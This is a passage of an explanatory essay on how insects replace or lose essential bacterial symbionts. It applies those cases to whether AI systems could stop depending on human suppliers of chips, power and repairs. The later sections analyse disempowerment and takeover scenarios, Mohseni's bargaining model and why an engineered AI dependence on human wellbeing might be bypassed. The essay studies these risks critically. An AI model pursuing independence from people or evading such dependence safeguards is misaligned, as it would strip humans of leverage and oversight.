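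Scale insects offer a broader test because they have acquired symbionts from one large group of bacteria, the Bacteroidota, at least ten separate times. Choi and colleagues compared 21 genomes from these ten lineages. The largest had 1.6 million letters of DNA and the smallest had 174,000. In one of the larger genomes, 27% of the genes appeared to be broken, as expected early in genome shrinkage.

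Although the lineages entered insects separately, they lost similar kinds of genes, including many for copying and repairing DNA. Only 114 genes were present in all 21 genomes. About three-quarters of these handle genetic information, and another fifth help make amino acids. The genomes come from different bacteria rather than from one bacterium followed through time, but similar losses in ten lineages suggest that decay is usual.

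*Cerorastrobacter* is the most eroded of the symbionts. Bacteria normally have three signals that mark the end of a protein. *Cerorastrobacter* reads one of them as an amino acid and has lost the genes for recognising the other two. Choi and colleagues don't know how it finishes its proteins, but suggest that the insect or another symbiont may provide what is missing.

The new partnership can last a long time even if the symbiont's genome starts to decay again. Three of the lineages have probably lived in scale insects for about 60 to 160 million years. Some inherited symbionts also avoid decay. Bennett and Moran describe a bacterium in earthworms that the young inherit from both parents. It still takes in foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. A replacement symbiont might avoid decay in the same way, but most replacements in sap-feeding insects pass only through the mother's eggs.

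### Living without a symbiont

An insect could escape the cycle if it no longer needed any microbe to provide the service. Krüsemer and colleagues mention that this could happen if the insect's food improved or if the insect acquired genes for doing the symbiont's work itself.

The Typhlocybinae, the leafhoppers that switched from phloem sap to the contents of plant cells, may have taken the first route, since plant cells provide a better balance of nutrients. Choi and colleagues suspect that switching between these foods also led some scale insects to lose symbionts and later acquire new ones.

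An insect that has replaced its symbiont with a better diet still needs amino acids, but it now gets them from its food. This ends its dependence on microbes but makes it more dependent on its diet, because it can no longer live on poorer food. A symbiont-free lineage of leafhoppers that went back to phloem would probably need a new symbiont.

The clearest evidence that insects can lose a symbiont without replacing it comes from soft-winged flower beetles, whose adults eat pollen. Wierz, Gimmel and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary history of tyrosine-supplementing endosymbionts in pollen-feeding beetles*, searched 58 species for a bacterium called *Dasytiphilus*. They found it in 27 of the 56 species from one subfamily. The other 29, all from North America, lacked it, as did the two species from another subfamily.

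The family trees of the beetles and bacteria suggest that an ancestor acquired *Dasytiphilus* once and that several North American lineages later lost it. Wierz and colleagues probably did not overlook it in those lineages, because it accounted for at least 56% of the bacterial DNA sequences from beetles that had it. They found no sign that another symbiont had replaced it in the other beetles, though they could not rule out individual cases.

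All 20 *Dasytiphilus* genomes sequenced in the study had genes for making tyrosine. Biologists don't know how beetles without *Dasytiphilus* get enough tyrosine, because they know little about what most of the larvae eat. Larvae that eat other insects might get more tyrosine from their food, or gut bacteria might provide it. Some beetles might manage with a weaker cuticle. Species in a related subfamily have soft cuticles and defend themselves with chemicals instead.

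These beetles show that losing a symbiont need not be fatal, but they provide little evidence about insects like the pea aphid, which need a symbiont to reproduce.

The second way out, in which the insect takes over the work with acquired genes, seems harder. In the best-studied sap feeders, acquired genes support the symbionts rather than replace them. Aphids, for example, make a protein from a gene of bacterial origin and send it into *Buchnera*, although the protein's function is unknown. To live on sap without *Buchnera*, an aphid would need complete, many-step pathways for several amino acids. Acquiring one or two genes is more likely to let the symbiont lose its own copies, which makes the partners more dependent on each other.

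### A cell that lost its mitochondria

The best example of an escape through acquired genes is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts. It has lost its mitochondria, which descend from a bacterium that lived inside an ancestor of all animals, plants and fungi.

Mitochondria normally use oxygen to release energy, so many microbes that live where oxygen is scarce get their energy in other ways and have only a reduced form of mitochondrion. They usually keep it because it makes iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins need.

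In *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, Karnkowska and Hampl (2016) describe how their team sequenced the *Monocercomonoides* genome and found none of the proteins typical of mitochondria. The missing proteins included the machinery that imports proteins into mitochondria and the usual pathway for making iron–sulphur clusters. The same methods found proteins from other standard parts of the cell, so the search could detect such genes. Microscopists had not seen mitochondria either.

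*Monocercomonoides* instead has a pathway called SUF, which its ancestors acquired from bacteria. When the researchers put two of its SUF proteins into yeast and another single-celled organism, the proteins stayed in the cytosol, the fluid outside the cell's compartments, so *Monocercomonoides* probably makes its clusters there. It still needs the clusters but no longer requires a mitochondrion to make them.

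Its close relative *Paratrimastix* also has SUF and lacks the usual mitochondrial pathway, but still has a reduced mitochondrion. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* reports SUF genes in six other close relatives. The simplest explanation is that a common ancestor acquired SUF before the *Monocercomonoides* lineage lost its mitochondrion, as *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* also concludes. The lineage would then have had a substitute before it lost the original, as an insect would if its new symbiont arrived before the old one disappeared.

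A host that has a substitute for one of its partner's functions still depends on the partner if it needs the others. The reduced mitochondrion of *Paratrimastix* carries out at least part of the cell's amino acid metabolism. *Entamoeba histolytica*, a human parasite, also seems to make its iron–sulphur clusters in the cytosol, using a different bacterial pathway. It has still kept a reduced mitochondrion, probably because the organelle makes sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form protective cysts.

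Escapes like this seem to be very rare. Karnkowska and Hampl knew of no organism besides *Monocercomonoides* that had lost its mitochondria entirely, and *Gregarine single-cell transcriptomics reveals differential mitochondrial remodeling and adaptation in apicomplexans* also calls it the only known case. Karnkowska and Hampl found only two well-documented losses of plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. One of those organisms is a parasite that replaced its dependence on the plastid with dependence on its host's metabolism.

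*Monocercomonoides* shows that a very old dependence on a partner can end completely, but it does not show that an insect could easily do the same. Most of the genes for mitochondrial proteins moved into the cell's own genome long ago, whereas *Buchnera* still has its own genes for making amino acids. A single-celled organism can also pass on any gene it acquires when it divides, but an insect can do so only if the gene enters an egg or sperm cell, or a cell that gives rise to one.

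### The lineages that left no descendants

Biologists can study replacements only in lineages that survived. Suppose 100 insect lineages lose a symbiont they need. Five acquire a replacement and the other 95 die out. A biologist who samples living insects finds only those five, so replacement seems to succeed every time, even though its true success rate was 5%.

The biologist would have found the same five surviving lineages if only six had lost their symbiont and one had died out, a much higher success rate of 83%. Known replacements therefore prove that escape is possible, but we can't tell from them how likely it is.

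Finding insects that survive without any symbiont doesn't solve the problem. If three of the 95 lineages had moved to richer food, the biologist would find eight survivors but still have no trace of the other 92. It also makes little difference if the new symbiont usually arrives before the old one is lost, because the biologist still wouldn't know how many lineages with a failing symbiont acquired another in time.

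Bennett and Moran suggest that symbiont decay may sometimes restrict an insect species' range so much that the species dies out. But they point out that most of these partnerships are millions of years old, so new host species must often have formed faster than old ones disappeared. Symbiont decay could still have ended many individual lineages, but not enough to wipe out aphids or cicadas as a whole.

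Choi and colleagues think that counts of symbiont origins and replacements are more likely to be too low than too high, because severe erosion makes separate arrivals hard to tell apart. Replacement may therefore be more common than the counts suggest, even if most lineages that lose a symbiont die out.

### How often does replacement happen?

Most sap-feeding insects have kept their oldest symbiont for a very long time. All known cicadas still have *Sulcia*, and nearly all aphids still have *Buchnera*. *Transitional genomes and nutritional role reversals identified for dual symbionts of adelgids* dates the psyllids' partnership with *Carsonella* to about 250 million years ago.

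The replacement rate in such histories is the number of replacements divided by the combined length of all the branches on the insects' family tree. This length is measured in lineage-years, so ten lineages that each exist for a million years add up to ten million lineage-years. As a rough approximation, suppose a group began as two lineages *T* million years ago and grew at a constant percentage rate to *N* species. The total is then (*N* − 2) × *T* / ln(*N*/2) million lineage-years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

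The table applies this formula to four groups, counting only replacements of the oldest known partner in the first three. The species numbers for aphids and psyllids come from Bennett and Moran. Von Dohlen and colleagues report about 70 species of adelgids and a history of about 90 million years. For the feather lice that Smith and colleagues studied, the table counts each of the 61 samples in Boyd and colleagues' later analysis as a separate lineage.

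| Group | Species | Age (million years) | Million lineage-years | Known replacements | Rate per lineage per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphids | 5,000 | 150 | 96,000 | 2 | 0.00002 |
| Psyllids | 3,000 | 250 | 102,000 | 0 | Unknown |
| Adelgids | 70 | 90 | 1,700 | 2 | 0.001 |
| *Columbicola* lice | 61 samples | At least 15 | At least 260 | About 24 to 36 | Up to about 0.1 |

A single aphid lineage would have about a 0.3% chance of replacing *Buchnera* in 150 million years. The replacement rate is more than 50 times as high in adelgids and could be thousands of times as high in lice, so no single figure can describe insects in general.

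Even the aphid figure is very uncertain. If replacements happen independently, a count of two is compatible with an expected number from about 0.24 to 7.2, which gives rates from 0.000003 to 0.00008. The partnership's age is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 80 to 200 million years. Biologists have checked the symbionts of only a small fraction of aphid species, so the true rate could be several times higher.

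The absence of known replacements in psyllids does not show that *Carsonella* is irreplaceable. If psyllids replaced it at the rate aphids replace their symbiont, we would expect about two replacements in the whole group, with roughly a 12% chance of none. Since biologists have examined only some psyllids, they could easily have missed one or two.

Counts can also rise quickly as biologists examine more species. In 2017, von Dohlen and colleagues estimated about seven partner acquisitions and replacements over about 260 million years in cicadas, leafhoppers, planthoppers and spittlebugs combined. The 2025 cicada dataset has at least 25 changes in cicadas alone, though most were from one fungus to another.

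These rates cover only replacements in lineages that still have living descendants, so they do not measure the chance that a lineage survives losing its symbiont. To estimate that chance, biologists would have to find wild populations in which some insects have recently lost their usual symbiont, and follow the lineages that die out as well as the ones that recover.

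## How much does this tell us about AI agents replacing human suppliers?

AI systems need people to make their chips, generate their power and repair their machines. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, describes a hope that this need will keep the relationship good for both sides, and finds versions of it among economists, legal scholars and the heads of AI companies. The insect replacements seem to weaken the case for that hope, because aphids needed *Buchnera* to reproduce and two lineages still replaced it. How much they weaken it depends on how closely AI systems and their suppliers resemble insects and their symbionts.

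### Two ways to draw the comparison

The comparison usually treats AI systems as the host, including AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The people who supply what these systems need are the old symbiont, and the robots or other AI systems that could take over their work are the new one. But the comparison also works in reverse, with people as the host and an AI system as the symbiont.

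| Role | In an aphid | AI systems as host | People as host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The aphid | AI systems | People and their institutions |
| Function the host needs | Essential amino acids | Chips, power, repairs and labour | Work such as writing, diagnosis or navigation |
| Old symbiont | *Buchnera* | The people who supply these things | The AI system now in use |
| Newcomer | A fungus or another bacterium | Robots and other AI systems | A newer AI system |

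When people are the host, replacement means switching from one AI system to another, and they may lose little by it. The danger is that they lose the skills they would need to manage without any AI. People also select which AI systems persist, since developers copy the models that serve them well and retire the rest. Mohseni compares this with domestication rather than natural selection.

If AI systems are compared to the host insect and people to its symbionts, people can be replaced. Today, people fit the role of host better, because they own the AI systems and decide which ones to copy. AI systems would fit that role better than they do now if they made those decisions themselves, or if their owners had no real choice because competitors would overtake them.

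### What AI systems still need from people

A new symbiont can take over in an insect only if it persists, reaches the host's offspring, outlasts the old symbiont and does the old one's work at a net benefit to the host. Similarly, a machine could replace human suppliers only if it kept working in the supply chain, helped to build the next generation of data centres (the buildings that house AI computers), and did the suppliers' work without people, well enough to be worth the cost.

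Robots are only starting to do repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, based on WIRED's reporting, describes trials of robots that swap cables, switch servers off and on, and reseat components. The robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. A Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the work in some roles, but this is one person's guess. Microsoft's *Project Silica robot picking* describes a research system in which one robot arm clears cables out of the way and another plugs in a transceiver, a part that connects a computer to the network. The arms completed the whole job in tests.

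Construction machines have gone further, but only at a narrow task. Ten autonomous machines drive nearly 1,000 steel beams into the ground each day at a Louisiana solar site that will help power Meta's largest data centre project, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. The machines can work only inside marked-off areas.

Replacing people throughout the supply chain would take machines that can switch between many tasks. Factories already have five million robots (Euronews, 2026, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*), but most repeat a fixed set of movements. Companies are developing humanoid robots as a more flexible alternative, though estimates of shipments differ. The head of a Chinese industry body said that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total (quoted in 廖,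 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) puts shipments for the same period at just over 22,000.

Shipments also overstate how many humanoids do useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Only a few thousand were working, and buyers got most of the rest for entertainment. Agility Robotics, one of the most established makers, had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026.

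The chip supply chain shows why automating one task may do little to reduce the need for people. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a chain that runs through design, manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, memory, packaging and assembly. Several stages have no ready substitute. ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, TSMC is central to making the most advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that a second chip designer helps little if both rely on the same factory or memory supplier. Switching to another chip may also mean rewriting software and retraining engineers.

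This is mainly evidence of dependence on a few companies, and a company that nobody can replace could still replace its own staff with AI agents. But the transition would take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, and predicts that large AI companies can keep expanding in the near term by acquiring more of the existing chips.

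Power is another constraint. At current growth rates, the largest AI training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, compared with 1.2 gigawatts for a data centre OpenAI is planning. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), energy costs for American data centres depend mainly on how quickly they can get power. The paper also cites reports of shortages of transformers and gas turbines, which would cause delays even if robots could install the equipment.

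AI also needs investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automation can pay for its own growth without savings from people's wages. Reaching that point depends on how much the economy saves and invests, not on a particular level of technology, so even machines that could do every job might depend on human savings for a time.

Machines have become lasting parts of the supply chain, and for some tasks they are probably worth their cost. But a replacement symbiont must also reach the host's offspring, and machines are much further from meeting the equivalent condition, since no known supply chain makes, installs and repairs its own machines without people. People are also still involved in providing every main supply. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that AI could build a mostly machine-run industry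 in space within several decades to a century, given much better robots and planning. That estimate is speculative, and space is a harder setting than Earth, where machines could take over existing factories one job at a time.

### Being needed as a form of protection

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. In this version of the comparison, the host is an economy or a state, people are its old suppliers and AI is the new one. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. Companies need workers, who influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

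AI could replace human suppliers without any AI system seeking power. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a rival that lets faster, cheaper AI make them. People and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. People would then become less able to do the work before AI had taken it over. This has no parallel in insects, because an old symbiont cannot decay in anticipation of a newcomer.

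Kulveit and colleagues also compare ideas to organisms that live in human hosts. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, because it needed people to spread it. If AI systems can spread ideas too, that limit weakens, as it does for a microbe that doesn't depend on its host's offspring to spread.

The historical part of this argument has some support. Mohseni cites research finding that governments tend to be less accountable when they depend little on taxes from their citizens. The forecast is less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even with such progress, citizens who still had the vote could tax AI profits and share them out, although Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those decisions.

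Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests that because people may have little to offer very capable AI systems, developers could deliberately make the spread of such systems depend on people. For example, they could design the systems to work properly only if people are doing well. Hendrycks calls this an artificial imposition that evolution may eventually bypass, but thinks it could help in the short term.

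The insect evidence suggests that an AI system's artificial dependence on people would be fragile. Natural selection removes aphids that lack a working symbiont, but an AI system that lost this dependence would lose nothing useful and might work faster or more cheaply. Its copies would tend to spread unless someone enforced the dependence.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) is more hopeful. In its mathematical model, people and AI can settle into a stable and beneficial coexistence under suitable governance, while too little or too much governance leads to worse results. However, the model includes governance as a stabilising force from the start, so it leaves open who could enforce the rules once AI no longer needed people.

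### When exchange can benefit both sides

Mohseni works out what people could get from an AI that does not care about them at all. In this model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x*, and the AI keeps 1 − *x*. The result depends on four quantities:

- *κ* (kappa) is the AI's capability, measured by how much it achieves per unit of resources when it is fully productive.
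- *θ* (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that remains without human support. It is 0 if the AI depends completely on people and 1 if it does not need them.
- *x̄* is the smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, the AI's productivity falls to the fraction *θ*.
- *x_h* is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

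Without people, the AI keeps all the resources but achieves only *κθ*. If it gives people a share *x* that keeps them working, it achieves *κ*(1 − *x*). The AI gains from the exchange only if *κ*(1 − *x*) is greater than *κθ*, which means that *x* must be less than 1 − *θ*. People gain only if *x* is greater than *x_h*. A share that is large enough to keep people working and leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if

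*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*),

where "max" means the larger of the two values. The capability *κ* cancels out, so a more capable AI can still gain from exchange if it remains dependent enough.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive for people. In Mohseni's calculations, people with a share *x* of the resources and a productivity of *s* get a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*). Before AI, they had all the resources at a productivity of 1, for a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They get the same payoff with AI when *sx* = 1, so *x_h* is 1/*s*, or 1/4. If *x̄* is no larger than 1/4, *θ* must stay below 3/4.

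At *θ* = 0.6, giving people any share between 25% and 40% would leave both sides better off. If people got 30%, the AI would achieve 0.7*κ* instead of 0.6*κ*, and people's payoff would rise from 0.63 to about 0.70. At *θ* = 0.8, the AI would gain only by giving people less than 20%, and even 20% would leave them with a payoff of 0.55.

The limit on *θ* rises as AI makes resources more productive for people. If AI made them 20 times as productive, people would need only 5% as much, and exchange could benefit both sides until *θ* reached 0.95, provided *x̄* was small enough. But at *θ* = 1 mutual benefit is impossible, because people add nothing to what the AI achieves and every unit they receive is a loss to it.

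Even an AI that depends completely on people could leave them worse off than before, because keeping them working may take less than keeping them as well off as they were. Suppose *θ* is 0, people need a 10% share to keep working, and a breakdown in bargaining would halve their original payoff. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them 10%. At a productivity of 4, their payoff would be 0.33, about half of the original 0.63, but they would accept because a breakdown would leave them with 0.32.

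People could also gain leverage from the ability to damage the AI if bargaining fails. For a fully independent AI in the example with a productivity of 4, the damage would have to exceed a quarter of what it could achieve with all the resources. This threat might secure people a good share, but the AI would do better without them.

Nobody has measured *θ* for today's AI, and its value depends on the period considered. If people stopped supplying AI tomorrow, many installed chips would run until the power or the cooling failed. Measured over an hour, the AI would look fairly independent, but over ten years it would look almost completely dependent. Anyone measuring *θ* would therefore have to specify how long the AI must run without people and whether it must also replace worn-out equipment.

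### Needed but easy to replace

AI could depend heavily on human labour without any one group of workers having leverage. Mohseni shows that if AI can buy a necessary input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if bargaining failed. For example, if ten equally good contractors offer to repair a data centre, any contractor who asks for more than the minimum loses the work to another. The contractors could regain leverage by acting together, for example through a union that controlled all the available repair workers.

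This is like the difference between needing a function and needing a particular partner. Cicadas have repeatedly replaced one fungus with another while still needing the same nutrients. Insects and fungi don't negotiate, but both cases show that a supplier can be replaced even when the need for what it provides stays the same.

If two AI systems bid for the same human workers, competition could raise the workers' share to 1 − *θ*, the full value of what they add. But as *θ* approaches 1, that value falls to zero, no matter how many AI systems are bidding.

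The suppliers with the most leverage are those that AI cannot replace, such as the firms that control key stages of chip production. In one of Mohseni's calculated examples, a small group controls what the AI needs and stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Long before then, the rest of the population stays better off only if the AI cares about people. People could therefore be better off on average while most of them were worse off.

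### What Mohseni's conclusion assumes

Mohseni's model does not show that AI will become independent. Mohseni assumes that as AI grows more capable, *θ* rises, AI gains bargaining power, and a breakdown in bargaining harms people more and AI less. Mohseni acknowledges that new kinds of work that only people could do might keep *θ* low. People might also find ways to remain able to seriously harm AI.

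The inequality also applies only to an AI that does not care about people. An AI that is fully independent could still give people a good share if it were well enough aligned, meaning that it gave enough weight to their interests. Let *α* be the weight on people's payoff, from 0 to 1. Mohseni shows that for both sides to be better off, *α* must be at least

*κx_h* / (*κx_h* + *b*),

where *b* is people's payoff before AI. With *x_h* = 1/4 and *b* = 0.63, the minimum is about 0.80 when *κ* is 10 and 0.98 when *κ* is 100. The exact values depend on the units used for the two payoffs, but the increase shows how a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal by leaving resources to people.

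The minimum would stay the same if AI made resources more productive for people as fast as it became more capable itself, because *x_h* would then fall as *κ* rose. Mohseni's claim that people would eventually need almost perfect alignment therefore holds only if AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. Mohseni accepts that an AI with limited goals might leave people alone, but expects one with open-ended goals to compete with them for land, energy and materials.

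Mohseni also considers the objection that some very unequal partnerships last, and replies with two examples. *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a substitute for it, and the number of American horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The horses are the closer comparison, since people planned and built the substitute, but they could not influence the decision to replace them. Both examples are also cases where the partner was replaced, so they cannot show how often replacement happens.

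### People as the host

People's dependence on AI matters here because people who forget how to manage without it have less to fall back on if bargaining fails. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this loss of skill on the erosion of the *Buchnera* genome. The paper's introduction likens people to the bacterium, which loses genes because its host does the work, but its discussion likens them to the host, losing abilities that a partner now supplies. The difference is important because a host can sometimes change partners, whereas *Buchnera* cannot live without its host.

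In their model, *H* is human capability and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Capability changes over time at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The part before the minus sign represents learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill. Here *α* is the speed of learning rather than alignment, and *ε* is a small term that lets people with no skill start learning. The part after the minus sign represents forgetting, and *β* sets its speed. In another equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are or when many others delegate. In simulations, human capability fell sharply once AI reached about 85% of expert performance.

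The evidence for this threshold is weak. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than other students once they had to work without it. They also cite a study in which doctors looked for bowel growths with AI help for 12 weeks and then found 21% fewer without it. These results suggest that some skills can fade quickly. But in each of their four cases, Park and colleagues chose the value of *β* to match a single observed decline. Such a fit has no degrees of freedom, as they acknowledge, so the equation could have matched a decline of almost any size.

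Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries. With three parameters, it accounted for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. However, they used internet adoption figures to represent delegation instead of predicting it, so the fit did not test the feedback that produces the collapse. They also accept that the data cannot show that technology caused the changes, and they call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

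Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible does not follow from their equation. They state that an unskilled population that stopped using AI would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of its full capability, with *α* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01. Solving the equation with those values gives ln(102) / (0.05 × 1.01), or about 92 time units. Recovery would be slow, but about 20 times faster than they say. People can also relearn from books, recordings and teachers, whereas *Buchnera* has no outside source for a lost gene.

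Practice could prevent some of the loss. In the simulations, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI kept about twice as much capability as those who didn't have to. The size of the effect is no more certain than the model, but pilots and doctors could test it directly by practising at different rates.

### Where AI differs from an insect

An insect cannot plan a replacement or arrange for its old and new microbes to overlap. It depends on which microbes it happens to encounter, and a newcomer that brings no benefit now cannot spread because it might become useful later. AI developers, however, can spend years on a robot that does not work yet and keep their human technicians until it does. In this respect, the insect cases probably understate how easily AI could replace its suppliers.

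People can respond to a newcomer, whereas *Shikimatogenerans*, a beetle symbiont with an eroded genome, hardly changed its gene activity when *Sodalis* invaded. Workers who see robots arriving can strike, retrain or vote for restrictions. Engineers can refuse to build the robots, and owners can refuse to use them. People are also designing and paying for their own possible replacements, which no symbiont does, so they have a chance to stop or change the process.

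Mohseni points out that an AI whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. People might then halt its development even if both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding commitment would avoid this, but it would have to hold against a much more capable AI, and people would be best placed to secure one early, while they could still halt development. Companies and countries would also have to cooperate, because one that held back alone could lose to its competitors.

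A single fungus can make all the amino acids an aphid needs, but AI needs many linked services, and a failure in one can stop the others. Suppose its supply chain has 20 essential stages and machines have a 95% chance of being able to run each one without people. If the chances are independent, machines have a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of being able to run the whole chain. AI could therefore still depend on people despite impressive progress at most stages.

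A robot that repairs servers also needs motors, sensors, chips and repairs, most of which people currently supply. A symbiotic fungus makes copies of itself from the food inside its host. Robots would have to do something comparable on an industrial scale before they could fully replace human suppliers. But they would not have to do the suppliers' work the way people do, and engineers could redesign data centres to make it easier for them.

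We have no sound way to use insect history to estimate how long it would take AI agents to replace human suppliers. Replacements of *Buchnera* are extremely rare even over millions of years, while companies can build a chip factory in a few years and change a robot's software in a day. Biologists can also compare thousands of insect lineages, but there is only one global supply chain for AI.

### What carries over

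The insects show that even a very old and vital dependence can end. This counts against any argument that AI will always need people simply because it cannot manage without them today. It does not show that AI will stop needing people, since most aphids still have *Buchnera*, and the lineages that lost a vital symbiont and died out have left no trace. The insects also provide no evidence about what AI systems would want or how they would treat people they no longer needed.

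An old symbiont can remain essential while its successor becomes established, so the old one's presence is a poor guide to how long it will last. Similarly, a data centre might employ almost as many technicians as ever until shortly before robots could do the whole job, so the number of people employed would give little warning. A better test would be how long each part of the supply chain could run without people, and whether it could replace its own worn-out machines. Mohseni likewise recommends monitoring how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.

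Finally, AI that replaced technicians with robots would still need the work the technicians did, just as the aphids that replaced *Buchnera* with a fungus still need what *Buchnera* supplied. Leverage would pass to whoever controlled the robots. If a few companies controlled them, most people would have to rely on those companies to share the benefits. If AI systems controlled the robots and everything needed to make more of them, people would no longer have any leverage as suppliers.
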